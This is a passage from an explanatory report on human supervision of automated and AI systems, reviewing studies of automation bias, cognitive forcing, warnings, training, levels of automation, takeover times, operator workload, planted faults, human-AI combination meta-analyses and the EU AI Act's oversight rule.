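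The proposal fits models of monitoring in which, as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* explains, people examine information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. But a check can take less effort than doing the task and still not be worthwhile. As with the financial briefs, even a check that catches every error is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than the average loss from accepting the answer unchecked.

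Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and an undetected error wastes an hour. Accepting an answer unchecked then loses three minutes on average. An explanation that cuts the check from ten minutes to five makes checking faster than doing the task by hand, but a sensible operator still won't check, because checking takes longer than the three minutes it saves on average. The operator would check if the explanation cut the time to two minutes.

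Several findings support the proposal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, reports that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. Readers can check such an explanation directly against the question. They may be able to do the same with the verbal logic problems, but they still have to match a written account of a visual pattern to the picture. Xu's results suggest that the effort of checking also depends on the reader. A physician can compare an explanation with what they already know, but a layperson may have no practical way to check it.

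The evidence also shows that the proposal is incomplete. An expert's explanation of a logic problem should be about as easy to compare with the text as an AI's, yet the experts' explanations helped much less. Cohen and colleagues did not measure the effort of checking, so their results can't show whether it explains the difference. Easier checking also doesn't guarantee better checking. More transparency made the students faster but hardly any better at rejecting wrong advice, and the redesigned record of an AI agent's steps did not help reviewers catch more errors. People may use an easier check to save time. A fluent explanation can also make an error seem less likely, and a person who expects no error has little reason to check, however easy it is.

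### Showing the limits of the process itself

An explanation usually comes from the same machine whose answer is in doubt. In ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed around 1990, designers instead identify the physical laws and limits that govern the process, such as the conservation of mass and energy, and draw them on the screen. The operator can then see an abnormal state as a broken pattern without combining separate readings in their head.

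At Three Mile Island, a high water level in the pressuriser misled the operators. A graph of the cooling water's temperature against its pressure, with a line marking where water boils, would have shown them that the water had reached boiling point. Steam would then have been an obvious reason to distrust the high level. The plant already measured temperature and pressure, but the operators had to connect the two themselves.

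Such a display can reveal faults that nobody predicted, because any fault that breaks a physical law disturbs the pattern. An alarm covers only the conditions its designers thought of. In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear operators in a plant simulator. The displays clearly improved situation awareness while operators were detecting events the plant was not designed to handle, but made no marked difference in events it was designed to handle.

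According to *Augmented Visual Feedback*, designers can either show all the data an operator might need, which makes the important item hard to find, or have the computer turn the data into a picture suited to the task. The system in *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* takes the second approach. It gives pilots real-time cues about the limits of safe flight when ice has formed on the aircraft, so they can see how much margin is left without first working out where the ice is.

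The display is only as accurate as its sensors and its designers' knowledge of the process. If it shows more water entering a tank than leaving it while the level stays constant, the operator knows something is wrong but not whether the cause is a leak or a faulty gauge. Medical diagnosis and software have few laws as firm as the conservation of mass, though some tasks have rules that can serve the same purpose. In the billing program that ignored refunds, a display that tracked whether charges and refunds balanced would have exposed the defect without anyone reading the code.

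## Do training and enforced reflection improve supervision?

A display that reveals a machine's mistake helps only the operators who look at it and understand it. Employers can also try to change how operators behave by making them think before they accept advice or by training them to expect mistakes. Both approaches have worked in some experiments and failed in others. Researchers have rarely checked whether the gains last for months or carry over to real work.

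### Early support for cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt fast thinking at the moment of decision, for example by making people pause before a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. It began in medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on people taking advice from AI. They showed 199 people recruited online photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

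Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to ask for it. The three kinds of forcing gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
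| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Enforced reflection made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. It did not improve overall performance. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time without enforced reflection and 67% with it, so it may have led them to reject some good advice.

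Buçinca and colleagues also reported that, on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. But the two groups gained about equally (21 and 17 percentage points) in finding the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong. People found the forcing versions more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so popularity with users is a poor guide to which safeguard works.

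Later tests were less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes an attempt to make people think by giving them only part of an explanation. When finding the shortest route through a network or correcting text, people relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but a full explanation worked better still.

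In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the experiment doesn't show that the exercises helped. People thought considering changes was more helpful than looking for assumptions.

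### A failing AI system and 48 medical participants

A supervisor may also have to notice when a system that used to work stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether cognitive forcing helps with this. Their 48 participants were 30 physicians, most still in specialist training, and 18 final-year medical students.

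Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%. For the last ten sounds, they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

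Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard each sound. The other half, the cognitive forcing group, listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the advice and could change their answer.

| | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of participants with the AI | 81% | 58% |
| Participants' confidence in their answers (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
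| Participants' trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Guessing would have given about 50%, since half the sounds were normal. When participants judged the sounds before seeing the advice, their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so participants hadn't become worse at the task. They often answered correctly at first, then changed their answer after seeing the advice.

Judging first did not help overall. In the last block of ten sounds, the group that judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. The effect of judging first differed significantly between blocks, but this gap is only about one sound in ten, and individual scores varied widely. The trial is therefore better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

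One possible reason is that forcing reveals a disagreement without showing who is right. On the last ten sounds, the AI contradicted every correct first answer and agreed with every mistaken one. Anyone who believed the 96% figure could reasonably have deferred to the AI, as in the earlier example of a doctor and a more accurate AI system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar. Participants' confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so they may have doubted themselves first.

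Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline. A decline is hard to detect without knowing the right answers, which the researchers didn't give participants. In the earlier worked case, an operator who saw only disagreements needed about 40 cases to conclude that a machine was probably broken, which is as many as this whole trial contained.

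Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The participants worked in a quiet setting and knew little about each patient, and many were still in training. The AI's accuracy always declined in the same order and ended at 0%, whereas real faults may be subtler or may come and go. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's errors on the last ten sounds from that of the mismatched pictures. Fatigue and time pressure would probably make oversight harder in a clinic, though doctors there would also have other evidence about the patient.

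The trial also shows why a hospital's definition of success matters. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. On the first ten sounds, participants failed the first standard, scoring 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time. On the other 30, they met the first standard by beating the AI but failed the second by doing worse than unaided participants.

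Each standard can be too easy to meet. Tossing a coin would have beaten the AI on the last ten sounds. A hospital should use the first standard if it would otherwise let the AI work alone, and the second if its doctors would otherwise work without AI.

### Warnings about AI errors

Warning people takes less effort than making them answer every question twice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. They judged 60 samples with AI advice and then 25 without it. The AI gave wrong advice on ten of the first 60, all with the same mix of colours.

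The table shows how often people misclassified samples with that mix.

| Experiment and group | With AI advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information about errors | 29% | 19% |
| 1: told that 80% of advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told that 20% of advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
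| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI system's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the first experiment found no significant difference between the two wordings. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third, at least while the AI was giving advice.

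People also kept making some of the AI's mistakes after it was switched off, so bad advice can affect an operator's own judgement. In the third experiment, after the AI was switched off, warned participants did not differ significantly from people who had never had AI advice. But they also did not differ significantly from unwarned participants, so the evidence that the warning protected them is weak.

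Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to stop participants from being misled by it. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who had AI advice said they had noticed errors, and their average estimates of the error rate were close to the truth. They still gave the wrong answer on about a third of the samples where the AI was wrong, even though people without AI found the task easy.

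### A nudge that adds a second opinion

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), some of whom had run the earlier trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how people see a choice in order to steer them, without removing any options. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

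Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based these ratings on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

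This gain is useful, but it isn't good evidence that reflection helps, because the traffic light gave physicians new evidence as well as a reason to think. It showed them which recommendations three other models had rated as doubtful. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. And the ratings may work less well on ordinary mistakes than on planted ones, because language models may make the same mistakes as each other. Physicians might then see a green light beside a wrong answer and check it even less.

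### Why the results differ

People in the heart-sound trial and in one version of the meal experiment had to decide before they saw the advice, so the form of forcing doesn't explain why the results differed. What people knew about the AI may matter more. Participants in the heart-sound trial had read that the system was 96% accurate, which gave them a good reason to abandon their own answers.

The studies also used different measures of success. Buçinca and colleagues found a benefit from forcing, compared with immediate advice, when they looked only at cases where the AI was wrong. Across all meals, forcing made no difference, much as in the heart-sound trial.

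The time available may also matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people who had made a first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had longer to think. The doctors and students could replay each heart sound as often as they liked, and some may have used the time to persuade themselves that a right answer was wrong. The emergency medicine study also cites evidence that giving advice before the first decision may balance speed and accuracy better under time pressure. If so, forcing people to decide before they see the advice may be least practical in the emergencies where a wrong decision does the most harm.

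Vicente and Matute say they can't identify why a warning works in one task and not in another. One plausible factor is whether the operator can check who is right. A warning can help someone who only has to look again at the colours of some cells, and a traffic light can show a physician which case to re-examine. A doctor who has already listened to a faint heart murmur several times may have nothing more to check.

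### Training with the machine's failures

Telling people to check automated advice has generally not worked well. In her second experiment with flight tasks, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could verify the automated aid's directives, the second that they must, and the third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong directives, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better, and it still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives. None of the training reduced omission errors.

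Letting people experience an aid's failures may work better than telling them it can fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice than those who had only been told it could fail. This fits the later experiment by Manzey's team, in which people who had seen the aid fail were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

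Experiencing automation failures in training may help people only with the kind of failure they have met. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to faults that did not trigger the alarm. Those participants relied less on the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made just as many commission errors. If so, operators would need practice with both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, though the small sample makes this result tentative.

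*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training has reduced the bias in some experiments, so this conclusion is fair only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

None of these experiments shows that the caution lasts for months. The model of how reliance builds up suggests that it would fade, since every correct answer rewards the operator for checking less. If it does fade, operators would need to experience new failures from time to time, perhaps in a simulator.

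Airline pilots practise emergencies in training, but what they learn doesn't always transfer to unexpected ones. In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency arose as it did in training, but less consistently and sometimes inappropriately when it came unexpectedly. Crews that always practise the same failures may be learning the routine of the exercise as much as how to handle the failure.

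### Accountability and a second crew member

Managers can also hold operators accountable for their decisions. This reduced errors among students in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. But in an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues, airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance.

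Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation, whatever the researchers had told them, checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may feel more responsible, and the researchers found the pattern only when they looked at the data afterwards. Professional pilots may also already know that they are responsible for the aircraft, in which case being told so by an experimenter would have little effect.

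In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone. Participants followed about 54% of wrong directives. If two people each did so independently, and either could stop the error, a pair would follow only about 29%.

The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, which explains part of this. Another possible reason is social loafing, or making less effort when other people share the job. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes of light missed more than twice as many in a group as alone. Skitka adds that a related NASA simulation with two-pilot crews also found automation bias, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. Adding a second operator may therefore reduce errors by less than a simple calculation suggests.

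### The Navy's training after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which ran for most of the 1990s. It covered displays, teamwork and individual judgement.

A course by Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson taught officers to treat their assessment of an unknown aircraft as a story and look for facts that didn't fit. The instructor then told them that an infallible crystal ball had shown the assessment to be wrong, and they had to explain how that was possible. In this exercise, the crew of the Vincennes might have asked how a military identification signal could appear if the aircraft was an airliner. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. In tests, officers who took the course noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more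 alternative explanations.

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to recognise signs of stress in one another and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. In a 1999 paper, they reported that trained teams performed better in simulated missions than untrained ones. The training addressed a weakness on the Vincennes, where the captain relied on what the crew told him and some of it was wrong.

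The evidence is more relevant to real work than evidence from most laboratory studies, because the participants were military officers doing realistic tasks. But the tests took place in simulations, soon after the training. Mistaken attacks on airliners are too rare to show whether the programme prevented any. Warship crews also change regularly, so navies would have to repeat team training to keep any gains.

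### Checklists

Checklists have the best evidence from real work, though even that is mixed. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported that the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, a difference that could have been chance. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and received help from the researchers, whereas Ontario's government had told its hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. Staff who only have to report using a checklist may tick the boxes without doing the checks.

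A checklist works best for steps that people know but may forget. In the earlier power grid example, the question "Is any nearby line out for maintenance?" could have led the operator to reject the assistant's proposal. But someone has to think of the question in advance, and general reminders may do little. The word "Verify" on every directive made no difference to the students in Skitka's study.

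### Imagining that a plan has failed

Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, proposed an exercise for finding problems that nobody has listed. In a premortem, people assume that their plan has already failed and write down possible reasons. A grid operator might imagine the parallel line tripping ten minutes after the switching, and so remember the line that is out of service.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem with 178 students who assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing strengths and weaknesses did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people think, and the experiment didn't show that students could tell good plans from bad ones or that they made better decisions. A premortem also takes time, so it suits an operator who is preparing for a shift or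 approving an AI agent's plan better than one who has a minute to act.

### General courses on bias

Medical schools have tried to teach people to recognise bias in their own thinking. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results. Mental health professionals who took such a course made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children, but medical students who learned cognitive forcing strategies made as many errors as before on computer-based cases. In another study, trainee emergency doctors said they knew more about these strategies after a course, but this doesn't show that they diagnosed patients any better.

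Studies outside medicine give better evidence that such gains can last. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that a single training game or video reduced several biases in laboratory tests, and that some of the benefit remained two or three months later. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the training would transfer by giving business students a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case was connected to the bias training. Those who had already taken the training were less likely to choose the solution that favoured their first hypothesis.

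This shows that general training can affect a decision that comes with no reminder of bias. However, the decision was a written exercise that gave students all the relevant facts. An operator has to look for those facts while doing other work, and a general course on bias doesn't teach how a particular machine fails.

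## How should work be divided between operator and machine?

Designers and employers define the operator's job by choosing how much the machine does, how many machines each person supervises, and how often that person still does the work by hand. Training and checklists change how operators do that job. Experiments suggest that the way the job is defined matters, although the evidence for the best-known finding is weaker than its fame implies.

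### More help, and a harder fall

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. While the machine worked, people with more automation performed better and tended to report a lower workload. When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation tended to do worse. They also tended to have poorer situation awareness. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

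Wickens describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robot arm past obstacles using three camera views. They steered unaided, steered along a line on the screen that showed the path to follow, or had an autopilot follow the line. For six trials the line was right, and the autopilot gave the fastest and most accurate results. On the seventh, wrong coordinates took the line into a table, and the warning for nearby obstacles also failed. The autopilot made performance much worse on that trial. The line alone did little harm, although it had also helped on the earlier trials.

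Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm is greatest once a machine moves from analysing the situation to selecting the action. Nine of their experiments measured how well people performed after a breakdown, and the average correlation between performance and the degree of automation was −0.34. Among experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, it was −0.90, where −1 would mean that more automation always went with worse performance. One possible reason is that people remember what they have worked out themselves better than what they have only watched.

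However, the −0.90 comes from just two experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin. In one, the life-support simulation with 56 students and three kinds of aid, the students had trouble returning to manual control only when the aid also carried out the repair, not when it just recommended what to do. That result would put the boundary between selecting an action and carrying it out. The pooled analysis also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so designers can't use it to estimate how much a given gain in routine performance will reduce performance in a breakdown.

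It is also unclear whether the effect occurs among experienced operators. Jamieson and Skraaning noted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four gave the theory little support. They then tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that situation awareness rose with more automation, while workload and the handling of failures did not change.

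Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve stuck while the automated system that helped the crews carry out procedures kept working, and a system that helps people manage faults could well improve how they manage a stuck valve. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the crews had reported feeling more out of touch when they had more automation. These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a refutation, but evidence from real operators is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open.

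### How long it takes to take over

In human-factors research, the out-of-the-loop problem arises when someone who has not been doing a task must suddenly resume it. Bainbridge warned that this person may lack both a current picture of the process and recent practice. Wickens adds that the first failure is the hardest to handle because nobody expects it.

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

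Drivers who have no reason to hurry can take a long time to resume control from an automated car. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. Ten seconds is more than the average driver needs but too short for the slowest, so the car also needs a safe way to stop.

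Drivers who take over from an automated car may not be fully in control at first. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again. This figure applies when the car asks for help, but in partly automated cars the driver has to watch the road throughout and may have to notice a problem unprompted. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings about such cars, with some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road.

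### Handing the task back now and then

Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine during a session instead of fixing the division in advance, partly to keep the operator involved in the task. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this with a simulated flight task like the one in the 1993 experiment on steady machines. Partway through, some people had to monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes. After the machine took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had left the monitoring to the machine throughout.

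The evidence for using a person's brain activity to decide when to switch is weaker. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used electrical signals from the scalp to measure how engaged 40 students were. For half of them, these signals switched a steering task between automatic and manual control. Each of the others received the same switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own signals. The two groups performed equally well, although brain-based switching improved situation awareness among students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency.

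In a second experiment, students could press a button to get ten seconds of automatic steering. Deciding when to delegate added to their work, and they reported a higher workload and did worse on another task than partners who got the same relief without asking for it.

The two studies' results may differ because Parasuraman's participants got back the task they later had to supervise, whereas Bailey's got back a different one. If so, power-grid operators who need to catch bad switching proposals should sometimes plan the switching themselves, and other extra work would not be a substitute. Giving them the planning on a fixed timetable may be enough, and would also avoid surprising them with a change of control during an emergency.

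### How many systems one person can supervise

Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote agent, a ratio that works only because the cars send requests for help. An agent who tried to watch all 43 by looking at each for five seconds would see the same car only once every three and a half minutes or so.

A time budget shows how many requests one person can handle. If each of N cars sends r requests an hour and each takes s hours to answer, the share of the agent's time spent answering is

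u = N × r × s

If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the agent starts on one:

wait = s × u/(1 − u)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each car asks for help once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds on average.

| Cars per agent | Share of time spent answering | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 36% | 17 seconds |
| 86 | 72% | 76 seconds |
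| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |

Going from 86 cars to 108 increases the workload by a quarter but more than triples the wait. An employer who checks only whether agents have spare time will see little warning of this. The agents' judgement may suffer too. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported that people redirecting simulated missiles in flight performed worse when they were busy more than about 70% of the time.

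Operators who share one queue can keep waits much shorter, because someone is usually free. This works only while requests arrive independently. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and Waymo said afterwards that a spike in its cars' requests for confirmation had created a backlog. Staffing for average demand is not enough when many machines need help at once.

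### Keeping the skill by doing the work

Operators who work manually to keep their skills from fading may need to practise the mental parts of the job rather than the visible ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

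Handling skills can fade too. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported that how precisely 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach depended more on recent practice than on how long ago they had trained. Long-haul pilots make few landings, so flying hours can be a misleading measure of their experience.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

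None of these studies assigned people to practise regularly and then tested them on an unexpected failure at work. Still, Casner's results suggest that operators could prepare for such failures by sometimes doing the thinking they usually leave to automation, which would take little time. A pilot could navigate without the computer, since steering by hand while the computer navigates doesn't exercise the thinking skills that fade fastest. Similarly, a few times a week, when the grid is quiet, a grid operator could work out a remedy before seeing the assistant's proposal. Cognitive forcing of this kind may be more useful as practice than it has proved as a safeguard on each decision.

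### Planting faults for the operator to find

Airport screeners practise on the job using software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. This is meant to keep screeners alert, and it also counters people's tendency to miss rare targets.

In the server example from signal detection theory, an ideal operator who treated misses and needless stops as equally bad caught only 5% of faults. If the employer adds 50 planted faults to every 1,000 changes, the operator sees a fault in about one change in 19. An operator who adjusts to that rate, but still treats the two errors as equally bad, catches 33% of faults, both real and planted, and stops about seven safe changes instead of almost none. If a miss does much more harm than a needless stop, this is a clear improvement, and the employer doesn't have to persuade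 the operator to weigh the two errors differently.

Planted faults also measure how often operators catch faults. Five real faults are too few to estimate an operator's catch rate reliably, even if someone later discovers all five. With 50 planted faults, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Anthropic's test of whether people refuse dangerous commands used the same idea.

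The calculation assumes that planted faults resemble real ones. This matters because, in the experiment by Bahner's team, practising with missed alarms did not make people better at catching wrong diagnoses. Planted faults also take up time, and someone must ensure the system removes them before they do harm. An operator who knows that ten out of eleven faults are tests may react to a real one without urgency. Screening software avoids part of this problem by revealing each planted item immediately, so an unexplained alarm must be real.

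### When a human check adds something

All these measures assume that a person should be checking the machine. The best-known evidence on that question comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI. If they had done better than both, they would have met the two standards that Schlicker and colleagues proposed for successful oversight.

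The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
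| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling a more accurate system.

These experiments used older AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But newer results resemble the old ones. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without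 the outliers. The agents may also have made mistakes that the small human audits missed. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so the shortfall probably isn't limited to older systems.

A more hopeful reading is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Human-AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also gave explanations. The evidence is tentative because no experiment had deliberately varied feedback. The finding is also less encouraging for operators than for researchers, because many operators never find out whether the machine was right.

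The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a person asked to repeat what the machine does better will mostly have chances to spoil correct answers. The education experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments caught 44% of its errors and objected to 10% of its correct answers. If every objection had reversed the result, and an uncorrected error did as much harm as a spoiled answer, their review would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, an uncorrected error would have to do more than 22 times as much harm as a spoiled answer for the review to help. A check is easier to justify when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, for example that a crew is working on a line the database lists as live.

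### What average accuracy leaves out

A human check can be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues made this point in 2024 about radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can have extremely serious consequences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine makes 100,000 decisions. Alone, it makes 1,990 ordinary errors and ten disastrous ones. With a human reviewer, there are only four disasters but 2,596 ordinary errors, because the reviewer overrules some good decisions. The reviewer therefore prevents six disasters and adds 606 ordinary errors, which is a net benefit if a disaster is more than 101 times as bad as an ordinary error. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, the reviewer would still appear to be a hindrance, because accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.4%.

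Few experiments could detect such a benefit. The machine in this example causes one disaster in 10,000 cases, and Berger and colleagues found that participants in a typical study judged only about 30. The meta-analyses therefore can't show whether human checks stop rare disasters, though people's record with rare faults gives reason for doubt. To find out, an employer would have to plant disastrous errors and count how many the reviewers stop.

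### Two rules that require human judgement

Legislators have mostly assumed that human oversight helps. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although exceptions are possible in policing and border control.

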